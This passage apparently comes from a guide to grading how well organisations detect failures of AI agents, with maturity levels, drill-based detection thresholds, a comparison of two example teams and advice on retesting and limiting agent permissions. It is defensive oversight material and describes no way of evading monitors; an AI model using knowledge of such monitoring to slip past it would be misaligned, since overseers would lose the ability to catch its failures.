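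| 4: Measured | Unannounced drills designed by someone outside the team, and regular look-back reviews | The 95% interval for detection lies wholly above 50% (9 of 10 is enough); the median time to recognition, with missed failures included, is under four hours |
| 5: Verified | Outside testers choose the failures and publish the results; every miss leads to a change and a new test | The 95% interval lies wholly above 75% (36 of 40 is enough); the median time is under 30 minutes |

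Alder and Birch would both be at level 2, assuming they pass the test call and the check against the bills. Alder has the documents for a higher level but found too few failures. Birch's results are good enough for level 4, but it has no playbooks, and its performance may depend on two or three experienced people who could leave. Birch could probably write the documents it needs in a few weeks. Alder has to find out why its monitors and staff missed seven out of ten failures, which is likely to take much longer.

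Results also go out of date. A detection rate measured on last year's agents may not apply after the company changes the model, the monitor or the tools the agents can use. A company should repeat at least the automated tests after each such change, and lower its maturity rating by one level if it has not run a full drill for a year.

Not every company needs level 5. Level 2 may be enough for an assistant that only searches internal documents, whereas an agent that can move money or run code on live systems probably needs level 4. If a company can't yet reach the level an agent requires, it can take OWASP's other option and remove the agent's riskiest permissions until it does.
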